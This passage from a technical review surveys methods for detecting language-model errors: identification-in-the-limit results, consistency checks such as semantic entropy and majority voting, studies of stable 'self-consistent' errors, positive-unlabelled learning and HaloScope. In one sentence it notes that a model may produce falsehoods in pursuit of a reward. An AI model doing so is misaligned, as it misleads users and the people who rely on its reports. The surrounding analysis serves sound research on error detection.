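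The paper's theorems concern identification and generation, but the limit on identification also applies to detectors. Running a working detector on each candidate, as in the second half of the proof of Theorem 2.1, rules out every candidate that contains a falsehood. This leaves only K and candidates strictly smaller than K. A smaller candidate lacks some true statement. When that statement appears in a pair, its partner is false, so the smaller candidate contains neither statement and can be discarded. Pairs therefore allow detection exactly when they allow identification.

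Where pairs do work, they can tolerate mistakes that positive examples can't. Suppose every statement is true except one, and the learner has to find the exception. If the stream of positive examples may contain a single mistake, the adversary can list every statement, and the stream looks the same whichever one is false. With pairs, the false statement has to be in every correct pair. In an example from Li and colleagues, statement 3 is false and the stream begins {3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}. The third pair is a mistake, so statement 3 is missing from one pair, but statements 0 and 4 are each missing from four, and all the others from at least five. A learner that always names the statement missing from the fewest pairs will eventually be right despite any finite number of mistakes, without being given that number. A detector can then return "errs" exactly when the model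 produces the statement the learner names.

### Traces attached to true statements

Extra information about true statements can also help a learner, without any labelled errors. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) studies a learner that receives positive examples together with a record of the steps by which a machine accepts each one. If the records are perfect, the learner can identify the class of all computable languages in the limit, whereas from positive examples alone it cannot identify even the class of regular languages.

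The file example shows how such records help. Suppose a machine with finitely many states reads a file line by line and accepts the files that the program can process. If the program has a limit, the machine never repeats a state while reading an accepted file, because it could go around the same loop again and accept files of any length. If the program has no limit, a long enough file must make the machine repeat a state, because it has only finitely many. So the learner can guess that the limit is the length of the longest file seen so far, and switch to ℕ once a trace contains a repeated state. The guess is eventually right, even though the learner sees only true examples.

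Peng and colleagues are motivated by language models that train on chains of thought, which are written-out steps of reasoning, but the theorem is not a guarantee about those. Its traces come from a machine that determines what is true, and a model's account of its own reasoning need not match any such machine. A checked mathematical proof is perhaps the nearest practical case, but nobody has such a machine for most questions about people or events. The traces can also be very long. Charikar and colleagues note that each step in the trace of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, includes the contents of its memory.

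Charikar and colleagues remove the machine and attach a colour to every prefix of a string, including the empty prefix and the whole string. Each candidate has its own colouring rule. They prove that for an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection identifiable. This works because whenever one candidate is strictly contained in another, some string in the smaller one has different colours under the two rules.

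For example, we can write n as a row of n strokes, so that the alphabet has one symbol and the theorem allows two colours. We colour the row red if the program can process a file of more than n lines, and blue if it can't. With a limit of five lines, the rows of one to four strokes are red and the row of five is blue. With a higher limit, or none, the row of five is red. The learner guesses ℕ until it sees a blue row, which gives the limit.

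But the blue colour on the row of five means that a claim about six lines is false. The stream contains no false statements, yet its annotations carry the same information as a negative label. Charikar and colleagues describe related work by Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade in which the annotation is more explicit and marks whether each beginning of a string is a correct string.

Someone also has to produce the colours, and the rule for them depends on the whole of K. The definitions even allow an annotator to encode the answer in the colours. If K is the i-th candidate, the annotator could colour the first i positions of every string red and the rest blue, and any sufficiently long string would then reveal i. The result refutes the claim that labelled errors are logically necessary, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't already know what is true.

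### How many labels, and how accurate

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs. In one sense, one is enough, because a single labelled falsehood from the model's output proves that the model errs. But labelling the right statement is hard, and in their game the adversary decides the order of the examples.

A detector can do better if it chooses which statements to ask about. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) show in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* that a learner that can ask whether particular statements belong to K can identify every countable collection by a step that depends on K but not on the order of the examples. The learner can ask about x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on in turn. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, and each disagrees with K at some fixed place in that sequence, so the answers rule them all out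 by a fixed step. Choosing the questions well can be much faster. In the file example, a detector could ask about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. If the limit is five lines, the fourth answer refutes a model that claims every n. If the limit is a million, refuting it takes 21 questions.

A detector of single statements can also make only a limited number of mistakes if the list of candidates is finite. It judges each statement by a majority vote of the remaining candidates and then receives the correct label. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and it discards them. With 1,000 candidates it can make at most nine mistakes, because ten halvings would leave fewer than one candidate.

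Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, obtain the same logarithmic bound for a generator that sees only correct examples. It gives each candidate a weight of 1 and produces the new statement whose supporters have the greatest total weight. After each example it discards the candidates that lack the example, and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that its own output didn't fit. They show that the total weight never exceeds the number of candidates, N. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, so

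2^(number of mistakes) ≤ N.

Neither bound limits the number of examples or labels. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two languages that share n statements. The generator makes at most one mistake, but it may not make it until step n + 1. A detector could likewise receive a million labels that all candidates agree on before it receives one that tells them apart.

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open the question of noisy labels. In the worst case, one wrong label is enough to make the result in Theorem 2.3 fail. Suppose every statement is true in one world, and only one statement, s, is false in another. The adversary lists each statement once and labels them all "true", which is correct in the first world but wrong about s in the second. A model that can produce every statement is free of errors in the first world but not in the second. No detector can distinguish the two worlds, because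 it receives the same labelled list in both.

Repetition helps if mistakes are rare enough. If every statement recurs infinitely often and only finitely many labels in the whole stream are wrong, the detector can follow the majority of the labels on each statement. It will eventually be right, though it may have to withdraw earlier alarms. If the number of mistakes can grow without limit, a low error rate may not be enough. Li and colleagues show this for pairs. An adversary can repeat one uninformative pair almost all the time and insert a wrong pair whenever the permitted number of mistakes rises. This defeats every learner that has to choose between two candidates, however slowly the permitted number grows.

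Other work on noise deals with false statements among the positive examples, and mostly concerns generation. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, consider generators that must stop making errors by a step that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. A single false example strictly reduces the set of collections for which this is possible, but adding any finite number more doesn't reduce it further. They also report a result from *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) for generators without a fixed deadline. When infinitely many examples are false, generation is possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of false examples tends to zero. These results don't determine how many wrong labels a detector can tolerate, because a detector has to judge whatever the model produces, including doubtful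 statements that a generator could avoid.

### Detecting a rate of error

That leaves the question of detecting only error rates above some threshold. For every rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which a generator can achieve that error rate but no lower one. This result is about generators, so it doesn't show whether a detector could measure the rate.

With labels, though, part of the question has a simple answer. True statements in the stream put a ceiling on the error rate, as before, and labelled falsehoods now put a floor under it (p(x) is again the probability that the model produces x):

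sum of p(x) over statements labelled false ≤ err ≤ 1 − (sum of p(x) over statements labelled true).

Both bounds approach the true error rate as the stream continues. Unless the rate exactly equals the threshold, one bound crosses the threshold after finitely many steps, and the verdict is certain from then on. Correct text supplies only the upper bound, so it can confirm that a model errs less often than the threshold but never that it errs more often. In the earlier model with four statements, correct text lowers the upper bound to 5% and no further. A label on the false statement raises the lower bound to 5%, which proves that the rate is above a threshold of, for example, 4%.

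Like the ceiling alone, this method is hopeless for free-form text. Random sampling needs far fewer labels if one accepts a small chance of being wrong. If a model errs on at least 1% of its outputs, the chance that n independent random outputs contain no error is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Someone who correctly labels 299 such outputs and finds no errors can therefore reject an error rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. This holds for any collection of candidates and requires no theory of what makes statements true. The same 299 labels can't rule out an error rate of 0.1%, since a model with that rate would pass the test about three times in four.

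## Checking a model against its own repeated answers

Labelling even 299 outputs requires someone who knows the right answers. Many detectors avoid this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with one another. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so its answers can differ. When they conflict, as with the three birthdays for Adam Kalai, some must be wrong. When they all agree, these detectors treat the answer as probably right, which is much harder to justify.

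### Sampling, grouping and measuring spread

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to longer texts. Suppose a model has written a short biography that gives 1962 as the person's birth year. The method has the model write the biography several more times and compares each sentence of the original with the new versions. If the new versions give 1958, 1971 and 1962, two of the three contradict the original sentence, so it gets a high score for inconsistency. A sentence that every version supports gets a low score.

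*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review of such methods, lists several ways to make the comparison: similarity scores, counts of short word sequences, question answering, tools that judge whether one text implies another, and prompts to a language model. Prompting did best in the original experiments, but it needs a separate call to compare each sentence with each new version, so ten sentences and ten versions take 100 calls. The test set contained 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, with a label for each sentence. *SelfCheckGPT* beat the other methods in the comparison, including some that used the model's own word probabilities. A sentence can mix true and false claims, though, so a warning about it doesn't show which part is wrong.

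Farquhar and colleagues reduce the disagreement to a single number, the semantic entropy. They first sample several answers to a question, ten in most of their experiments. They then put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, they measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −(sum over all groups c of p(c) × ln p(c)).

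Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If the model's word probabilities are available, they supply p(c). If not, the share of the sampled answers in each group works about as well. For ten answers that split 5/3/2, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy here is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0, because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A detector flags the answer if the entropy exceeds some threshold.

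None of these steps uses labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The tools that test for implication were trained on labelled sentence pairs, but those labels indicate whether one sentence follows from another, which a person can decide without knowing whether either is true.

The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and so flagged a correct answer. Questions with many right answers are a more basic problem. If a model is asked to name a physics laureate and gives ten different correct names, the entropy is 2.30. A biography can also continue correctly in many ways. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured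 the entropy of new answers to those questions.

The main experiment tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old, on five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers.

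They claimed to detect only arbitrary errors. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C, which is right, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They explicitly excluded systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and errors that it repeats because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. The AUROC of 0.790 was measured on errors of every kind, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary ones.

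### Two worlds with the same outputs

Those exclusions reflect a limit that better sampling or grouping cannot remove. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, a month before the announcement of the literature prize. Suppose also that two possible worlds are the same up to that point, but Jon Fosse wins the prize in one and Haruki Murakami wins it in the other. The training text is identical in both worlds, so we can take the model to be identical too. If it always answers "Murakami" when asked who won, its semantic entropy is zero in both worlds, but its answer is true in only one.

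The same holds for any other function of the outputs, such as a vote or a long series of follow-up questions. Let X stand for all the outputs the detector collects, and f for whatever it computes from them. If X has the same distribution in worlds A and B, then so does f(X), and therefore

P(f(X) = "wrong" in A) = P(f(X) = "wrong" in B).

If this shared probability is r, and the answer is true in A and false in B, the detector makes a mistake with probability r in A and 1 − r in B. These average to one half whatever r is, so over the two worlds the detector does no better than a coin toss. The argument covers only detectors that rely solely on the model's outputs, so a detector that could read a newspaper from October would not face this limit.

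Conflicting answers are a partial exception because they can prove that a model errs, as the three birthdays showed. When answers exclude each other, the share that is wrong is at least one minus the share of the largest group. If ten answers split 5/3/2, at least half are wrong. Complete agreement gives a minimum of zero, which doesn't prove that the model is right.

One reply is that a model's outputs depend on the world through its training text. If Murakami had won, newspapers and encyclopaedias would have reported it, and a model trained on those texts would probably answer "Murakami" because it was true. For most facts that people ask about, a different world would have produced different training text, and therefore different outputs. A model also tends to put most of its probability on one answer when many texts repeat a fact, and to spread it over several answers when few texts mention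 the fact. Agreement among repeated answers can then be evidence of correctness.

How strong the evidence is depends on how often the model agrees with itself when it is wrong. Suppose it is right on 70% of questions, and that all ten samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Among the questions with full agreement, it is right on

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%.

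If its wrong answers were as stable as its right ones, agreement would leave the figure at 70%.

I think this reply refutes the claim that outputs alone can't carry evidence. But finding the 80% and 20% figures requires checking answers against the truth, so although a consistency detector runs without labels, someone needs labels to know how far to trust it. Training also ties a model's answers to what people write, which isn't always true, so a model can repeat a popular misconception as consistently as a well-documented fact.

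### How voting can entrench an error

Majority voting uses the same repeated samples to choose an answer, returning the most common one. This often raises accuracy, but it helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* that, with two options and independent samples, the vote converges on the right answer only if each sample is more likely to be right than wrong.

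The table gives the chance that the majority answer is right on each of two questions. A single sample is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on the other.

| Samples | 60% question | 40% question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

On the 40% question, a majority of 15 samples is right about 21% of the time, and taking more samples lowers that further. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish the two questions, because the sampled answers to both approach a 60/40 split, which has an entropy of 0.67 whichever side is right. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but they don't help determine which answer is true.

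With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as in a 40/35/25 split where the 40% answer is correct. As with two options, drawing more samples makes the answer the model produces most often more likely to win.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common stable errors are and how well detectors catch them. They took the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most probable next word, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). A wrong first answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. This definition is strict enough to class some very stable errors as inconsistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would repeat it in all 15 samples only about 46% of the time.

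The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but roughly the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

For the detection tests they used four models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They made one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers in both. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.)

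| Detector | Uses correctness labels | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | No | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | No | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus second model | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy showed the same sharp drop on all four models and both datasets, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

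The definition makes this result nearly inevitable. An answer that 15 samples repeat will have an entropy close to zero when the detector draws its own samples, and no correct answer can have an entropy below zero. Suppose every error has zero entropy, and so do eight out of ten correct answers. The errors tie with those eight and score lower than the other two, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

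The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force them to fail. Average word probability and the probes don't use repeated samples, yet they also do much worse on these errors. Whatever makes these answers stable seems to also make them resemble correct answers inside the model. The resemblance is only partial, since the probes keep a good part of their accuracy.

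The same experiments weaken a conclusion that Farquhar and colleagues drew. They argued that arbitrary errors must make up a large part of all errors, because semantic entropy beat their label-trained classifier, which could in principle catch errors of every kind. This argument depends on the classifier being good. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes beat semantic entropy even on inconsistent errors in six of eight comparisons.

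To improve detection, Tan and colleagues add a second model. They feed it the question and the first model's answer, train another probe on its activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On Llama's self-consistent errors in SciQ, this raises the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA instead, it rises from 0.73 to 0.83. A second model with only 3 billion parameters helps somewhat, but larger ones help more. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gives zero weight to the probe on the smaller model's activations.

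The method relies on the second model not sharing the first one's mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Part of this low overlap may simply reflect the larger model's making fewer errors, and other pairs of models may share more of theirs. The second probe also learns from answers with correctness labels, so this is not a way of doing without them. (The labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. In a manual check of 300 of its labels, a person disagreed with one.)

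### How often agreement misleads on hard questions

SciQ and TriviaQA mostly test recall. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used questions that need more reasoning. They came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer-science course put these questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples each time and 265,000 in total.

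Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and prompt, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The table shows what would happen on GPQA if a system trusted every answer with at least 80% agreement.

| Model | Majority answers wrong overall | Share with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
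|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For the largest model, high agreement among repeated answers lowered the chance of error only from 52% to 48%. The model was no more accurate than the mini version on these questions, but it gave the same answer more often. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tested it got a confidently wrong result, meaning at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples correct. Neither changing the prompt nor repeating the question removed these errors.

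Ding's study has several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are. Ding repeated part of the comparison with known model versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. The large and mini models were both 48% accurate, and the large model's answers again agreed with each other more (89% against 82% on average). The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement was also a worse guide to correctness for the large model.

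Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked why a model's repeated answers to a question agree so much when they are wrong. The model may tend to give a particular wrong answer to each question, so that even independent samples often match. Samples from the same run may also resemble each other for some further reason. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used the model's other runs on each question to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in runs where the majority was wrong.

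For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, about 86% of the samples in these runs agreed with the majority. The simulation gave about 79%, which is 91.5% of the real agreement. If the wrong votes had been spread evenly over the wrong options, the figure would have been under 40%. Across the models and prompts in Ding's data, the simulation accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59–78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with four runs of 32 samples per question, and the simulation accounted for practically all of the agreement on both sets of questions.

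The GPT-4.1 runs came from many people using different prompts, while every open-model run used the same procedure, so the effects of model family and procedure can't be separated. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has a source of agreement that open models lack. Allowing the preferred answer to vary from run to run more than accounts for the gap on AIME, and differences between prompts could easily cause such variation.

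The open-model results are more useful for detecting errors. If a model repeats a wrong answer because each answer is drawn independently from the same fixed set of preferences, drawing more answers will only confirm those preferences, as in the 40% example. The analysis doesn't show where the preferences come from. They could reflect errors in the training text or something specific to how the question is written.

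### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they may reject some wrong answers along the way. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three such open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They compared agreement across samples with the confidence the models stated when asked for a number from 0 to 100. The figures are average AUROC values with eight samples.

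| Signal | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of both | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Agreement still helps predict whether these models' answers are correct, even in history and law, where it did worst, with an AUROC of 0.67 in both. Combining it with stated confidence worked better than adding samples. In mathematics, two samples with both signals gave an AUROC of 0.84, higher than eight samples with either signal alone. Del and colleagues suggest that the advantage in mathematics arises because reasoning models do much of their training on problems whose answers a program can check. If so, a label-free detector may work partly because the model was trained with a verifier's labels.

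A detector can achieve a high AUROC over many questions by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it misses the errors that matter most here. In a small additional test, Ding put 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, and sampled ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. These percentages are rough because the test had so few questions, and Ding could not control the randomness of the sampling, but the results suggest that internal reasoning doesn't remove stable errors.

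### Changing the conditions between samples

A wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly may still change when the question is presented differently. In another of his tests, Ding shuffled the answer options. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, and the model chose the same option by content under every order on only 35% of the questions. All the models in the test also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement between repeated answers to multiple-choice questions therefore reflects an option's position in the list, and a detector could expose this by shuffling the options between samples.

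Iwase and colleagues instead cut off each chain of thought after three quarters of its length and have the model complete it again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in every combination of five reasoning models and four sets of science and mathematics problems. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, 66% of correct answers reappeared, compared with 22% of wrong ones.

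This can find the right answer in some cases where ordinary majority voting fails. If the same reappearance rates apply to the two-option question with a 40% chance of the right answer, a sample is right and reappears with probability 0.4 × 0.66 ≈ 26%, and is wrong and reappears with probability 0.6 × 0.22 ≈ 13%. If only answers that reappear count, the right one wins about two to one. In their two-option model, the right answer wins as long as its chance on a single sample exceeds about 25%.

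These rates are averages over problems on which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer, so they leave out problems it got wrong every time. The pattern was less useful on problems from AIME 2025, where the same model was stronger and 62% of its wrong answers also reappeared.

A detector can also have the model check its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gave ten models paired tasks about 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or drug interactions. In one pair, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. In another, it produces an example with a list of attributes, and then judges whether the example has them. One model listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then rejected its own description. Such a conflict shows, without any outside label,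 that at least one of the two steps is wrong.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency between the two steps with how often it reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, after adjusting for their scores on a standard medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

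The comparison covers only ten models and doesn't establish a cause. Much of the association disappears without a test in which the model writes an incomplete justification and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent on such tests and would also miss an absent safety warning, so this tendency, rather than consistency itself, might explain the result. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept, so the finding is more relevant to choosing between models than to detecting individual errors.

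### Which errors repetition exposes

Checking consistency works best on questions with one right answer where the model doesn't strongly favour any of several candidates, such as an obscure date or the exact target of a drug. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, whether they come from a misconception in the training text or a recurring flaw in its reasoning. Varying the prompt, the order of options or the reasoning path can change some of these answers, but the two-worlds argument still applies as long as the detector uses only that model's outputs.

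The trend Tan and colleagues found also means a consistency detector may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 30 are self-consistent, and the detector catches all the others. If a larger model halves the other 70 but still makes 30 self-consistent errors, the detector catches 35 of 65. Users see fewer errors in total, but the detector's catch rate falls from 70% to 54%.

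## Estimating errors from unlabelled data and several judges

A detector that sees only one model's answers can't tell whether an answer the model gives consistently is true or false. It may be able to if someone adds an assumption about how correct statements were collected, or brings in other judges that make different mistakes. Nobody then has to mark any output as wrong. Either way, the detector relies on an assumption instead of labels, and checking that assumption usually takes labels.

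### Trusted statements as a random sample

Sometimes a set of statements is known to be correct, and a much larger set has not been checked. Statisticians call learning from such data learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes this problem in a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The database lists only proteins that belong in it. The only examples a biologist can give of proteins that don't belong are "all other proteins", and some of those do belong but haven't been added yet.

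Let x be whatever the detector can observe about a statement, such as its wording, and call a statement "labelled" if it is in the trusted set. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions:

P(labelled | x, wrong) = 0

P(labelled | x, correct) = c, for every x.

The first means that the trusted set contains no falsehoods. The second means that it is a random sample of all the correct statements, so that each of them had the same chance c of getting in, whatever its subject or wording. A statement is then labelled only if it is correct and the random draw picks it, so P(labelled | x) = P(correct | x) × c, and therefore

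P(correct | x) = P(labelled | x) / c.

A classifier can learn the top half of the fraction without any negative examples, because it only has to tell trusted statements from unchecked ones. Take 100 statements that look alike to the detector, of which 75 are correct, and let c be 0.2. A fifth of the 75, which is 15, are in the trusted set, so the classifier gives statements of this kind a probability of 0.15. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.75, the true share. (For a statement outside the trusted set the figure is slightly lower, 60 out of 85 or about 71%, because the 15 trusted ones are all correct.)

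This avoids the impossibility result because a claim's absence from the trusted set is now some evidence that it is false. It wasn't in the detection game, where the adversary could hold back a true statement for as long as it liked. In the file example, successful runs alone couldn't show whether the program had a limit. Suppose instead that the trusted set is a random fifth of all the true claims, and that the longest file in it has 1,000 lines. If the program could also process files of each of the next 50 lengths, the chance that all 50 claims would be missing is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000.

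### When the sampling rate is recoverable

A detector that only ranks statements doesn't need c, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. To get probabilities, Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over trusted statements held out of training. They tested this on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, labelling a fifth of the positives. Using 20 held-out points, they estimated c as 0.193, against a true value of 0.2.

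The estimate also assumes that statements resembling the trusted ones are always correct. Suppose the detector has only the 100 lookalike statements above. Every trusted statement among them scores 0.15, so the estimate of c is 0.15 instead of 0.2. Dividing 0.15 by 0.15 gives 1, so the detector classifies all 100 statements as correct, including the 25 false ones. This is a problem for detecting hallucinations, because they look like true statements.

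The trusted and unchecked statements also have to come from a single sample. Elkan and Noto point out that the share of correct statements can't be determined if the trusted ones come from an encyclopaedia and the unchecked ones from a model's logs, which would be the more natural arrangement. Suppose the encyclopaedia's statements are 60% of kind A and 40% of kind B, the model's outputs are 30% A, 20% B and 50% C, and the model's correct outputs have the same mix as the encyclopaedia. All the C outputs must then be wrong. If all the A and B outputs are correct, half of the model's outputs are wrong. If half of the A outputs and half of the B outputs are wrong too, three quarters are wrong, but the data would look the same. The data therefore show that at most half of the outputs are correct, but they don't set a minimum.

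Web text breaks both of the original assumptions, because it contains falsehoods and covers some truths far more thoroughly than others. Suppose a correct statement has a 25% chance of appearing in the text if it concerns a famous person and a 5% chance if it concerns an obscure one. If three quarters of the correct statements concern famous people, the average chance is 20%. Suppose also that 75% of the statements in each group are correct. The classifier's scores will be about 0.19 for famous people and 0.04 for obscure ones, and dividing both by 0.2 gives estimates of 94% and 19%. Both estimates should be 75%, and they differ only because the detector has learned to distinguish famous people from obscure ones.

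Some methods can handle biased samples. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) describes two, one that estimates a separate chance of inclusion for each example and one that restricts how the bias can arise, and proposes a more general assumption. Any of these might suit a protein database whose curators can explain how they choose entries. Using them on web text would require knowing a good deal about which true statements nobody has written down.

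### HaloScope and its use of labels

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, dispense with the trusted set and start from a model's unchecked outputs alone. They treat these as a mixture in which a share π is hallucinated:

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) × P(truthful) + π × P(hallucinated).

By itself this equation can't sort the outputs, because any division of the pile into two parts satisfies it. The sorting comes from an assumption about the model's internal activations. The method feeds each question and answer through the model, records the activations at the last word fragment, and subtracts their average so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. A standard decomposition then finds the k directions in which the cloud is most spread out. Each output gets the score

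ζ = (1/k) × (sum over directions j of σⱼ × (position along direction j)²),

where σⱼ is larger for directions with more spread. Outputs that score above a threshold T get the provisional label "hallucinated", the rest get "truthful", and a small neural network trains on these provisional labels.

The method relies on hallucinated outputs being a minority and lying further from the centre than truthful ones. Outputs could also lie far from the centre because they are long or concern an unusual topic. If a model were wrong most of the time, the truthful answers might be the outliers, and the method would then learn reversed labels.

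Even so, it did well in the original tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached an AUROC of 0.79 with Llama 2 7B, against 0.62 for semantic entropy. A classifier trained on the same outputs with correctness labels reached 0.81. With directions taken from TriviaQA instead, the method's AUROC on TruthfulQA was still 0.76.

This may not amount to detection without labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold on a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs. They don't state how they compared the options, but the obvious measure is AUROC, which needs labels. A hundred labelled examples would not be trivial compared with the 512 unlabelled TruthfulQA outputs used for training. Du and colleagues did use labels for another choice. For the model OPT 6.7B, they compared three places within a layer at which to read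 the activations, got AUROC values of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.73 on TruthfulQA, and used the best one for their main results.

HaloScope did much worse in a later comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors under a common procedure. Its version of HaloScope used training labels to choose the number of dimensions, the direction and the threshold, yet averaged 0.61 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained fully on labels averaged 0.81. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, averaged 0.76 without any labels. This was not an exact replication, because *OpenHalDet* used newer models and by default averages activations over the whole answer instead of taking the last fragment. But if details like these make the difference between 0.79 and 0.61, anyone who applies HaloScope to a new model will want labelled examples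 to check how well it works there.

### Accuracy from agreement

Unlabelled outputs are more informative when several judges vote on each one. The judges may be people, models or detectors, and nobody needs to know beforehand how accurate they are.

Let y be +1 if an output is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and let judge i vote vᵢ = +1 or −1. There are again two assumptions. The first is symmetry, meaning that judge i is right with the same probability pᵢ whether the output is correct or wrong. The second is independence, meaning that for any given value of y, one judge's mistake does not change the probability of another's.

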